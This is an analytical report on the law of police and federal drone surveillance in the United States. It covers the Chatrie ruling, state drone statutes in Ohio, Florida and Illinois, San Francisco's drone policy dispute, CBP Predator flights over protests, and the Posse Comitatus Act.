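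The Court left open whether the search was illegal and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant was specific enough, and supported by probable cause, at each of the three steps. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether the officers' good faith allows the evidence to be used. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed, because officers, not a judge, decided whose data to examine. The majority added that police may still act without a warrant in an emergency.

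Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote because he considered the location records Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export or delete them, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorized access.

Alito, now in dissent, thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the ruling would almost certainly not help Chatrie and because Google has stored this data on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer search the data for the police. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that part. On the main issue, Alito argued that *Carpenter* did not apply because the police had obtained only two hours of data, centered on a public place, from a service that users choose to turn on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that argument. In her own dissent, she accepted *Carpenter* but said Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily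 disclosed.

Alito also asked why location data should get more protection than bank records, which can show that someone pays a psychiatrist or donates to a church. The majority answered that location data is far more revealing, but that answer is less convincing now that people pay for almost everything by card.

### When the government takes the pictures

*Chatrie* concerned phone records held by a company, so its reasoning only partly fits pictures that police take themselves. Kagan's point about picking two hours from a complete record applies well to AIR and weakens Wilkinson's argument that short tracks are harmless. But Kagan set *Knotts* aside partly because phones go indoors with their owners, whereas AIR's cameras could follow a person only as far as a clinic door.

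The justices might also vote differently. Gorsuch's property theory gives little protection to someone in a police video, because the police own the video. But the argument about sharing data with a company does not apply when police do the recording, and Alito thought in *Jones* that 28 days of police tracking was too long.

A lawsuit over license plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, may test this. Two residents, represented by the Institute for Justice, challenged the city's network of Flock Safety cameras. On January 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city, as its lawyers announced in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026). The judge found that the cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). WHRO (2026) reported that the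 cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months, or between three and four times a day.

| Case | Period at issue | What the data showed | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones* | 28 days | A car's position, to within 50 to 100 feet | Yes, because of the trespass; five justices also objected to the long tracking |
| *Carpenter* | 7 days | A phone's rough position, about 101 times a day | Yes |
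| Baltimore | 45 days or more | Everyone outdoors, once a second in daylight | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | 2 hours | A phone's position, about every two minutes | Yes |
| Norfolk | About 4.5 months | One car, three or four times a day | No, but the residents have appealed |

In a brief filed before the ruling, the Institute for Justice (2025) argued that gaps in coverage should not decide the case in Norfolk's favor, because phone records and aerial pictures have gaps too. They do, but Norfolk's gaps are much larger. Three or four sightings a day might reveal a commute and a regular appointment, while AIR could show every stop along the way. The judge wrote that the answer in Norfolk was "not today", which leaves room for a different answer as networks grow.

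The appeal went to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case. The Norfolk judge ruled five months before *Chatrie*. The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in location tracking* reported that some legal scholars expect *Chatrie* to affect plate readers. Flock Safety emphasizes in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that the case dealt with phones that record people's movements inside homes and other private places. Flock has an obvious interest in that reading, but Kagan's treatment of *Knotts* gives it real support.

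### Fifteen minutes or thirty days

In the earlier example, two men quarrel outside a shop, and a drone arrives, films them for 15 minutes and leaves. Under *Katz* and *Knotts*, filming the street is probably not a search. *Ciraolo* and *Riley* govern what the drone records of nearby back yards. *Chatrie* probably changes little, because its rule on short periods matters only if there was a search. Even then, a real emergency could excuse the lack of a warrant.

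Now suppose the city stores video from its drones and street cameras for 30 days, the standard limit in Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*. A detective gives the software a picture of one of the men and asks for every clip of him. In 30 days, a camera running day and night records 720 hours of video, 2,880 times as much as the single flight. *Carpenter* is the closest Supreme Court precedent, because the detective can retrace a month of the man's movements without having suspected him beforehand. In Maryland, Virginia and the other states of the Fourth Circuit, the Baltimore ruling also binds federal trial judges.

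The result would still depend on how often the cameras recorded him, and the Supreme Court has not said how many sightings are too many. At four sightings a day, the city could rely on the Norfolk decision, at least until the appeal is decided. The case would look much more like *Carpenter* at a hundred a day, although the city could point out that its cameras never followed him indoors.

A shorter request to the same archive is harder to classify. The detective might ask only where the man was during the 15 minutes before the emergency call. That video lasts no longer than the drone flight, but the detective has picked it from a month of recordings of everyone. This could be a search if the complete record was what mattered in *Chatrie*, but it probably isn't one if the decision depended on phones going into private places.

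Drone flights can also build up an archive. A department that sends drones to 30 calls a day and keeps 15 minutes of video from each would have 225 hours after 30 days. Even if no single flight is a search, looking through all the footage for one person might be, particularly if the drones keep returning to that person's neighborhood.

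## State and city rules: Ohio and San Francisco

Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first drone-as-first-responder program in 2018. By February 2026, over 1,000 American public safety agencies held the federal waivers needed to run one. Some may never start a program, but *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) describes police departments lining up to launch. State and city rules largely determine how much these programs must respect privacy.

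A drone answering an emergency call soon flies out of its pilot's sight, which the FAA's Part 107 rules normally forbid, so a first-responder program mainly needs permission to do that. The Santa Ana, California, police manual distinguishes two kinds of FAA permission. An authorization lets a department fly within set boundaries, and a waiver lets it depart from particular Part 107 limits.

Until April 2025, a police department typically had to write its own safety case and could wait months for the FAA's answer. The FAA then moved to a simpler, more standardized process, and approvals often came within days. The agency reviews how the drone will avoid helicopters and what happens if it loses its radio link. It does not review where the camera points or how long the police keep the video, because its job is the safety and efficiency of the airspace. A city that wants privacy rules in place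 before the first flight now has much less time to write them.

### What Ohio's law requires

House Bill 251, Ohio's new drone law, passed the state House by 94 votes to 2 and took effect on October 6, 2026. Ohio already required warrants in some situations involving manned aircraft, but its law did not specifically address drones. Newspapers described the new law accurately but with nearly opposite emphases. The Blade's *Ohio bill authorizing warrantless police drone surveillance to become law* (2026) stressed what police may do without a warrant, while McGowan's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* led with the warrant requirements.

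Ohio's main rule, in the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.61* (2026), requires officers to get a warrant before they fly a drone into a house or other place, or use it to look inside, if they would need a warrant to enter and search the place in person. The rule covers businesses as well as homes, according to *Ohio Law Sets New Rules for Police Drone Searches, Surveillance* (2026). Prosecutors in a criminal case cannot use video recorded in violation of this rule, or anything the police learned from it.

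The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.62* (2026) then lists nine kinds of surveillance that need no warrant:

- patrols within 50 miles of a national border, to stop people or contraband from entering illegally
- emergencies, including when someone is about to destroy evidence
- flights before, during or just after a weather or environmental disaster
- crash scenes, traffic jams and ordinary traffic enforcement
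- recording evidence at a crime scene
- flights in navigable airspace, without physical intrusion, to observe what the naked eye could see anyway
- collecting information from a public area where police reasonably suspect criminal activity
- a threat assessment before a large event that may put the public at risk
- drone research, training and testing with a school, university or other partner

The border exception covers Cleveland and Toledo because both are within 50 miles of the boundary with Canada, which runs through Lake Erie. Police there may use the exception only to guard the border.

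Ohio's crime scene exception could mislead officers. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police spent four days searching an apartment where a man had shot an officer, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a general exception to the warrant requirement for murder scenes. If Ohio police flew a drone through a suspect's home and relied only on the state exception, the video would be admissible under state law, but a court could still exclude it under the Fourth Amendment.

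### An emergency call, a protest and a back yard

Suppose the two men from the earlier example are quarrelling outside a shop in Columbus. The caller's report probably gives police reasonable suspicion of a crime in a public area, so they can send a drone without a warrant. If the men go inside and the drone follows them to the window, police need a warrant or an emergency, and a visible gun might count as an emergency.

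Ohio's drone law has no rule about software that labels a gun, and one provision could make a label harder to challenge. *Section 4561.64* of the Ohio Revised Code (2026) lets a defendant obtain what a drone recorded about him but not information about the system's "operational capabilities". A prosecutor could argue that a classifier's error rate is one of those capabilities. If the court agreed, the defendant would see the video and the label without learning how often such labels are wrong. He could reply that the exemption protects only the technical conduct and security of the flight, and that the Constitution gives him a right to test the evidence.

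A protest on the same street gets almost no protection. The exception for large events covers an assessment beforehand but not filming the crowd. However, police can also observe from navigable airspace what anyone could see, or collect information if they suspect a crime in the area. They don't have to suspect a particular person, so one broken window could justify filming everyone in a square. Even if neither of these exceptions applied, the law would not exclude the video, because its exclusion rule covers only the interiors of houses and other places.

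A fenced back yard is the hardest of the three. An officer generally needs a warrant to climb the fence and search, but the Ohio rule refers to the "interior" of a house or place, and it is unclear whether that includes a yard. Police will probably rely on the exception for navigable airspace, which repeats the reasoning of *Ciraolo*, the 1986 case about a police plane over a yard. They would have more trouble if they used a zoom lens to see something the naked eye could not. *H.B. 251 Bill Analysis* (Marcy, 2026), the official summary for Ohio legislators, lists *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* as a ruling that a drone flight violated the Fourth Amendment. The Michigan Supreme Court made no such ruling, so the summary made existing protection look slightly stronger than it was.

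The Maxons would gain little from the Ohio law. The law applies to police officers and the agencies that employ them, so a township zoning office that hires a drone contractor appears to fall outside it. Its exclusion rule applies only in criminal cases.

Police must document each surveillance flight, including its planned and actual path, its duration and its purpose. These records are public unless Ohio's public records law exempts them. Police must also keep video that is relevant to a case until they no longer need it, but the law sets no deadline for deleting anything else. The law creates no right to sue and no fine for officers who ignore it. If police illegally film an innocent person's bedroom, that person has no criminal trial at which to exclude the video and would need a remedy from another law.

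### Florida and Illinois

Before Ohio's law, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 18 states that required a warrant for some police drone surveillance. Ohio brings the total to at least 19. This count is a poor guide to how well each state protects people, because the exceptions differ so much.

Florida and Illinois take the opposite approach to Ohio. Both forbid police to gather information with drones except in cases listed in the law.

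Florida's 2013 statute allows flights with a warrant, or when police reasonably suspect that they must act quickly to prevent danger to life, serious property damage or a suspect's escape. It also addresses *Ciraolo* better than Ohio's law does, because it presumes that people on private property can expect privacy if nobody standing at ground level in a lawful place could see them, even if a drone could. This protects a yard behind a high fence, and it binds local governments as well as the police. Legislators added an exception in 2021 that lets police film crowds of 50 or more people. The agency must have written rules on storing and releasing the images and on protecting the crowd's constitutional rights, and its head must approve the flight in writing.

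Illinois loosened its law in 2023, after a gunman on a rooftop killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park. A new exception lets police fly drones over parades and certain other public events, but not political protests. Police may also send a drone to an emergency call if the sole purpose is to find victims, help them or coordinate the response.

| | Ohio | Florida | Illinois |
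|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | No specific limit | Police may film crowds of 50 or more under written rules | The exception for public events excludes protests |
| Deleting video | No deadline | Each agency writes its own policy for crowd footage | Generally within 30 days, except for evidence |
| Face recognition | No rule | No rule in the drone statute | Banned on the drone; allowed on its video only in narrow emergencies |
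| Illegally gathered evidence | Excluded from criminal cases if police broke the rule on interiors | Excluded from criminal cases; people can also sue the agency | Presumed inadmissible in court and administrative cases |

Illinois has the strictest of these laws for ordinary police work, and its exclusion rule would apply to many cases like the Maxons' if the police had flown the drone. None of the three laws has a specific rule for software that identifies objects. An Illinois department barred from running face recognition on a live drone feed could still run a gun detector on it if the flight was legal.

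### How San Francisco got its drones

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires elected officials to approve police drones and their uses, rather than listing the flights that need a warrant. The law classifies drones as military equipment, along with armored vehicles and other items. Before police acquire or use such equipment, the city's governing body must pass an ordinance adopting a written policy that states its authorized uses, and any new use needs further approval. Officials must consider whether something cheaper would do the job and whether the policy protects civil rights, as the Quaker organization AFSC explains in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*.

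On March 5, 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, a ballot measure from Mayor London Breed, with 54% of the vote. It requires police to use drones "to the maximum extent possible" to fight crime, subject to the city's privacy policies, according to the San Francisco Police Department's draft order *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), which quotes the measure. It also exempts police drones from the city's surveillance ordinance. Other city departments still need a drone policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, Bultman (2026) reported in *Proposed SF Drone Policy Threatens Privacy, Advocates Warn*.

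City voters cannot repeal a state law. A week before the vote, Asja Steeves, who manages policy for the police department, told colleagues in an email that "Prop. E does not supersede state law." The local site Broke-Ass Stuart published the quote, citing the San Francisco Standard. Steeves advised the department not to buy drones until it had gone through the AB 481 process. The department acquired six anyway on May 1, AFSC found, and began flying them two weeks later. Later that year, the Board approved a policy that covered car chases, active criminal investigations and other listed uses, but not patrols.

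Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the department's use of drones has outpaced its written policy. They count about 350 deployments in 2024, over 1,100 in the first eight months of 2025 and over 3,500 in the first five months of 2026, a rise from fewer than 50 a month to about 700. In June 2025 the department accepted a $9.4 million donation that paid for more drones and ten new launch sites, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025).

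Stolen vehicles prompt more flights than anything else, followed by robberies, burglaries and reports of a person with a gun. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, watched an operator in the department's control room follow a reported stolen minivan for several blocks. The operator told officers he could see only a driver, and plainclothes police moved in after the van parked. The case is a good example of what supporters want from the program, because officers did not have to chase the van through traffic and the drone had a specific reason to be there.

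AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* (2026) lists 7,481 flights from May 2024 to June 2026, with a median length of 14 minutes. At the average length of about 17 minutes, 700 flights a month produce up to 200 hours of video. Melendez and Myers found that police fly mostly over the Mission, South of Market and Tenderloin neighborhoods. A Tenderloin resident therefore has a better argument based on the Baltimore ruling than someone in a quiet suburb, although 200 hours of scattered clips is still far from a daily record of a whole city.

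### The 2026 policy and the arguments over it

In June 2026 the San Francisco Police Department sent its civilian overseers, the Police Commission, a new draft order. It would allow drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of banned uses such as harassment, personal business and using the drone itself to apply force. Officers can be deployed on patrol, so drones could be too. Operators could also close a call without anyone going to the scene. Proposition E normally requires public consultation before the commission considers a change like this, but Police Chief Derrick Lew waived that requirement. Lew (2026), in *DGO 10.12*, cited the feedback the city had already received and a need for immediate action.

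Writing for the EFF, Lipton and Hussain warned that the draft could bring general surveillance of the city with few limits. The fullest legal case against it is *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, the ACLU of Northern California and other groups. When a drone answers a call, the call limits where it goes and when it leaves, but on patrol, police can watch first and look for a reason afterwards. According to the letter, Chula Vista, which has the longest-running program, bans general patrol flights. Culver City, Corona and Woodland have similar limits.

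The letter also argues that the department had already broken AB 481 by flying patrols that the 2024 policy did not cover. In summer 2026 the Board passed a resolution approving "continued use" of the drones as the department's annual report described it. The public defender objects that state law requires an ordinance, passed before the new use begins. The text of AB 481 supports this, and if the Board could approve new uses afterwards, the department would have little reason to ask first.

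The police department had answered many of these points earlier, when the city's Department of Police Accountability, which investigates complaints against officers, reviewed the draft. In the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*, it rejected a request for guidance on how drones change people's expectation of privacy. It wrote that officers' drones in public airspace are "extensions of their own eyes" and that the U.S. Supreme Court lets officers look down from a lawful altitude. This fairly summarizes *Ciraolo* but is a poor guide for police in California, where *People v. Cook* requires a warrant to watch a home's yard from the air.

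On protests, the department replied that it wanted to catch criminals and was "not interested" in monitoring people who exercise their First Amendment rights. That reply appeared in a comment table and does not bind the next chief. Police have already flown drones over large gatherings, including the city's Pride celebration and the Outside Lands music festival, according to flight logs that Gazetteer SF examined. Police might have a good reason to fly over a festival, such as looking for a crowd crush or a gunman, but the June draft did not require them to have one.

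In the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 Public Comment Joint Responses* (2026), one resident complained that the city had put a launch pad on a fire station roof outside the window where the resident got dressed. The department replied that the law protects privacy by stopping police from keeping public footage, and that living beside a fire station is noisy. Deleting footage after 30 days does not help someone who objects to officers watching live.

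In July 2026, WIRED reported that an unsecured link had left the San Francisco Police Department's live drone feeds open to anyone for about six months. The footage showed detentions, homes and homeless people. At a commission meeting in September, a police captain said the department had closed the leak but did not know who else had watched, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). The commission delayed its vote and told the department to answer its critics.

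On October 14 the commission voted 5–1 for an amended policy that gives the critics part of what they wanted. It bans "general surveillance" and requires a warrant before police use a drone specifically to look into a home or an enclosed private yard. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, calls the warrant rule the most significant change. The rule brings the policy much closer to *Cook*. But the policy also permits flights for "public safety", and a drone circling the Tenderloin on a Friday night could count as either that or general surveillance. The Board of Supervisors still has to approve the policy.

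### What a city council can control

San Francisco's supervisors have more power over police drones than one would think from the arguments about Proposition E. Under AB 481, they can refuse to approve a use, such as patrols, or attach limits to it. Private donations of drones also need their approval. Councils in states without a law like AB 481 usually have to rely on the police budget and their own ordinances.

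Only the FAA can set flight paths and altitudes, so a council that wants to keep drones from filming through bedroom windows has to regulate the camera. For example, it can require operators to point the camera at the horizon until the drone reaches the scene of the call. The council cannot exempt police from the state constitution or AB 481. San Francisco's supervisors must also follow Proposition E, because a council usually cannot change a measure that voters passed unless the measure allows it.

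Once footage leaves the city, a council has little control over it. The June draft let the program's manager share video with "relevant partner agencies" under existing law and agreements. San Francisco can require its own police to delete a clip after 30 days, but a federal agency that received it on the second day can keep it much longer. The public defender's letter proposes that the police share video only with agencies that accept the same limits in writing. That would help, although the city would struggle to check whether another agency complied.

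Political pressure may matter as much as legal authority. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes routine policy hearings that have turned into heated fights. AB 481 contributed to this by requiring police to ask for approval in public.

### Do the drones work?

Police usually defend drone first-responder programs by citing how quickly the drone arrives and how many calls it lets them close without sending an officer. Chula Vista's police department has published updated figures on both for years, and says drones have made a patrol car unnecessary on thousands of calls.

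The claim about speed is plausible because a drone launched from a rooftop flies in a straight line and does not stop at traffic lights. But a drone with a camera cannot stop a fight or treat a wound, so a department should also report whether officers came sooner or people fared better. Outsiders cannot check even the speed claim in San Francisco because, according to AH Datalytics, the city's public data include the date of each flight but not the takeoff time.

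Closing a call remotely can save an officer a pointless trip, and it may prevent a dangerous encounter if the caller reports a man with a gun but the drone shows a man with an umbrella. The count of calls closed this way does not show how many would have ended quickly anyway, or how often the operator missed something. San Francisco's accountability department asked how police would document these decisions, because it had already found that officers neglected their duty by closing calls improperly. The police department replied that it could not respond without knowing more about those complaints.

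In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), a San Francisco police officer said crime had dropped another 20% in 2026 and gave drones much of the credit. The citywide drop can't show how much drones contributed, because Proposition E also loosened the rules on car chases and allowed more cameras, and crime was already falling before 2026. A better study would compare similar calls with and without a drone, ideally by assigning drones at random when several calls came in at once. The department says its researchers are evaluating the program with outside academics.

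The claim that drones reduce police violence has even less support. When a member of the Santa Ana Police Oversight Commission (2026) asked about it in March, a police commander answered that no current data showed such a reduction. The claim is plausible, since an officer who knows that a suspect is unarmed has less reason to shoot.

### Who can see the video

In 2021 Arturo Castañares, the publisher of *La Prensa San Diego*, asked Chula Vista for all the drone video its police had recorded that March. The city refused. California's public records law exempts records of police investigations. The city argued that this exemption covered every flight, and a trial judge agreed.

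A state appeals court overturned that decision in December 2023, in *Castañares v. Superior Court*. It divided the videos into three groups. Police can withhold video that is part of an investigation file and video they took to find out whether someone had broken the law. They cannot use the exemption for video from flights that only gathered facts, such as a flight to look at a water leak or a stranded driver. The court sent the case back so the trial judge could sort the footage and consider the city's other arguments, including the privacy of people in the videos and the work of blurring them.

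The ruling is a sensible compromise. The public cannot judge a drone program from clips that the police choose to post, but most people don't want a neighbor to obtain video of their yard. Flight logs are less intrusive, though they help only if police fill them in properly. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague and missing entries in San Francisco's logs.

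San Francisco police must normally delete video with no value as evidence after 30 days. This also reduces what the public can obtain under the *Castañares* ruling, because much of the footage that the court made available is of that kind. The limit protects the people in the video from later searches, but a resident who hears about a flight months afterwards, as Suzanne Brock did in Sonoma County, will probably find that the video no longer exists.

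## Military and federal drones over Minneapolis and Los Angeles

Ohio's warrant rule and San Francisco's drone policy bind local police, but states and cities generally cannot tell a federal agency how to do its work. In 2020 and 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew Predator drones over protests in American cities. The Air Force flies a version of the same aircraft, the MQ-9, in wars. CBP is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so the laws that restrict soldiers did not apply to its flights.

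### What the Predators did

On May 29, 2020, four days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sent a Predator drone from an Air Force base in North Dakota to circle over the protests. It stayed for about 90 minutes at nearly 20,000 feet, Gizmodo reported. CBP told reporters that "federal law enforcement partners in Minneapolis" had asked for live video, but DroneDJ noted that the agency did not name them. Soon after the drone arrived, CBP learned that nobody needed it any longer and sent it home, according to DroneXL (2020).

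The drone's video is public because Emily Crose, a network security professional, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It mostly shows clouds, according to Privacy International's *US CBP releases aerial surveillance video of Minneapolis protests*. The flight probably revealed little about anyone on the ground, but only because of the weather.

CBP told Congress about the Minneapolis flight. A spokesperson said its air division "routinely" helps local police who ask, according to WRAL's *Customs and Border Protection drone flew over Minneapolis to provide live video*. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2020) wrote to DHS about it a week later. Government Technology's *Predator Drone over Minneapolis Stokes Surveillance Fears* reported that Democrats on the Homeland Security Committee also asked for records. These were requests for information, not findings that CBP had broken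 the law.

In 2018, the DHS inspector general found that CBP had "not ensured effective safeguards" for images and other surveillance information from its drones, according to the watchdog group POGO. CBP's policy was to delete such data after five years, while San Francisco police may normally keep drone video that has no value as evidence for about a month.

In June 2025, raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) set off protests in Los Angeles. Amateur flight trackers noticed aircraft without call signs circling for hours over downtown and nearby Paramount, and used air traffic control radio to identify them as Predator drones. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) then confirmed that it was flying the drones to support ICE, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*. KFI AM 640's *Predator Drones Monitor Protests, Sparking Civil Liberties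 Concerns* (2025), citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that ICE and the military received live video. The flights continued for at least four days after the first weekend, according to palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*.

CBP described the work as "officer safety surveillance" and denied watching activity that the First Amendment protects, according to FLYING's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA*. That denial is hard to accept in full because a camera that films a crowd to protect officers also films the protesters in it. DHS also published some of the footage online while calling for local officials to crack down on protesters, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Markey's office released.

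All of CBP's Predators are unarmed, according to The War Zone's *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*. 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year* used public records to count at least 50 CBP drone flights for ICE in a year, though some may have used aircraft smaller than Predators.

CBP may soon automate more of this work. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records that the government published on November 6, 2026. CBP's Border Patrol is looking into drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor. Software would then detect, identify and track "items of interest", including people it suspects of crossing illegally, before alerting an agent. The system could therefore launch a drone and pick out a person to follow before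 anyone had looked at the video. CBP has not decided to buy it. The plan is to use it at the border, but that is also where CBP mainly uses its Predators.

### Why a civilian operator matters

The Fourth Amendment applies to CBP as it does to the police. Under *Ciraolo* and the other aircraft cases, CBP could probably defend a short flight over a crowd on a public street. Protesters would have a better case if agents used stored video to trace individuals, as police used stored phone location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

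A First Amendment claim faces a different obstacle, because the plaintiff must show a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people argued that Army surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking freely, but the Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown such an injury. A protester filmed by a Predator would have the same difficulty unless, for example, agents had used the video to detain them.

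If the Air Force had flown the same mission, a court might also have had to decide whether soldiers were enforcing civilian law, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids. A posse comitatus was a group of people whom a sheriff could call on for help. The Act makes it a crime to willfully use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force as a posse comitatus "or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

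The Posse Comitatus Act grew out of Southern Democrats' opposition to the federal troops who had guarded polling places in three Southern states in 1876 so that newly freed Black men could vote, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025). The Act nevertheless became the main legal barrier to using the military as a national police force.

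To decide whether troops broke the Posse Comitatus Act, courts ask whether they exercised compulsory power over civilians, took a direct and active part in law enforcement, or pervaded the work of civilian agents. The Air Force did not break the Act when it told civilian officials about an unidentified aircraft. A Navy investigator broke it by searching for people sharing child pornography and giving his findings to local police.

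The closest precedent for a drone comes from the 1973 standoff at Wounded Knee, South Dakota. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a federal judge classed military aerial photography as passive help, which the Posse Comitatus Act allows. That reasoning covers a drone that maps a burning neighborhood. It is less convincing when a live feed guides agents to a suspect, because the drone's crew is then helping to make the arrest.

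### Lending a drone and flying one

Starting in 1981, Congress wrote more detailed rules on military help for police. They are now in sections 271 to 284 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code:

- Section 271 lets the military give police information that it collects during normal training and operations.
- Section 272 lets it lend them equipment and facilities.
- Section 274 lets military personnel operate equipment, including for aerial reconnaissance, when the head of a federal law enforcement agency asks. It covers listed purposes such as drug, immigration and counterterrorism cases.
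- Section 275 requires regulations that keep troops from directly participating in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity" unless another law authorizes it.
- Section 284 allows further support against drugs and organized crime, including reconnaissance from the air and the ground.

These rules make it easier for the Pentagon to lend a drone than to supply a crew, and they leave it unclear what a crew may do. If the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Air Force to follow a suspected smuggler through a city for a week, section 274 would appear to allow the flight. But if a court decided that a week of tracking was a Fourth Amendment search, the smuggler could argue that section 275 barred the crew from taking part. Court rulings that treat more kinds of tracking as searches strengthen that argument. The government would reply that Congress specifically approved aerial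 reconnaissance.

The military already has a larger role at the border. *Contested Skies* (Fallon, 2026) analyzes Operation High Eagle, which put U.S. forces at the center of a law enforcement effort against drug cartels' drones.

The Posse Comitatus Act applies to the National Guard only when the president takes command of it, which lawyers call federalizing the Guard. Guard troops normally answer to their state's governor, even when the federal government pays them.

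| Who operates the drone | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|
| CBP, the FBI or another civilian agency | No |
| The Air Force or another regular armed force | Yes |
| National Guard under the president | Yes |
| National Guard under a governor | No, but state law and Pentagon policy may limit the flight |

Guard crews may still have to answer to the Pentagon for how they use military aircraft. The Air Force Inspector General investigated the Guard's flights of RC-26B planes, which are piloted surveillance aircraft, on June 1–4, 2020, during the protests over Floyd's death (*RC-26B Operations 1*, 2020).

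The best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president use troops to enforce the law when a state's governor or legislature asks for help, when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that state authorities cannot or will not protect. President Eisenhower used it in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The Insurrection Act lifts the ban on military policing, but the Fourth Amendment still applies, so soldiers normally need a warrant to search a home.

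### The Pentagon's rules for its own drones

The Defense Department limits its domestic drone flights more tightly than Congress does. In August 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis signed *Guidance for the Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems in U.S. National Airspace*, which replaced a memorandum from 2015. Flights that support civilian authorities need approval from the defense secretary or the secretary's delegate.

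Other Pentagon rules restrict what a crew may record. Instruction 3025.21, on support for law enforcement, treats surveillance or pursuit of people and vehicles as direct assistance that troops generally may not give. Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, lets military intelligence units collect aerial images that include US persons, a term that covers citizens and permanent residents, if they are not directing the collection at a specific US person. To target a specific US person, they need another approved reason, such as a counterintelligence investigation. A unit could photograph a flooded city full of people but would need further grounds to follow one resident's car.

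The 2015 memorandum allowed armed drones in the United States only for training, exercises and testing. This is a weak safeguard because a defense secretary can waive or replace an internal policy without telling the public. The 2018 guidance is reliable evidence of the Pentagon's policy in 2018, but a flight today could operate under newer instructions.

### Newsom v. Trump

In June 2025 President Trump took command of about 4,000 California National Guard troops and sent them to the Los Angeles area, along with about 700 Marines. He relied on section 12406 of Title 10, not the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president federalize the Guard during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Governor Gavin Newsom sued, arguing that Trump had no right to take command and that the troops were illegally doing police work.

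After a three-day trial in August on the troops' police work, Judge Charles Breyer ruled for California on September 2. He found that troops had accompanied ICE on about 75% of its operations in and around Los Angeles through mid-July. In Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, over 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents at a marijuana farm, although there was no specific threat. Elsewhere, soldiers blocked roads and helped control crowds.

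The government argued that the president has an inherent constitutional power to protect federal property, staff and operations. Pentagon officials had told the troops that this power allowed security patrols and traffic, crowd and riot control. Government lawyers cited *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the army could help clear obstructions to the mail. Breyer answered that *Debs* arose from a rail strike that had paralyzed much of the country and did not address when a president could use troops for everyday law enforcement. He also pointed out that the Posse Comitatus Act allows only exceptions that the Constitution or Congress "expressly" authorizes.

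Breyer has the better argument. Almost any federal employee could face some danger at work, so the government's exception would let soldiers accompany tax inspectors. But he accepted that troops may guard federal buildings. He also thought that a Marine who detained a veteran outside one for about 25 minutes had not broken the Act, because the incident was isolated.

On June 10 a representative of U.S. Army North, the command in charge of the deployment, told federal agencies by email to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance" in their requests for troops. Breyer treated this coaching as evidence that officials knew they were evading the Act. The email bears directly on drones, because a drone crew that detects, monitors and reports on a crowd is carrying out surveillance.

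Breyer's order barred the military from using its troops in California for arrests, searches, crowd control, evidence collection and several other tasks, unless a valid exception applied. The order doesn't list surveillance, but its list is not exhaustive. If a Guard crew under federal command filmed a protest so that prosecutors could charge people, that would probably count as collecting evidence. The crew would have a much stronger defense if it only warned soldiers at a federal building that a crowd was approaching.

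The Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2025) temporarily suspended the trial court's order that same month. The government filed its main brief, *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025), in December. Even without a suspension, other judges would not have to follow a trial court's reading of the Act, so military lawyers cannot treat the ruling as settled law.

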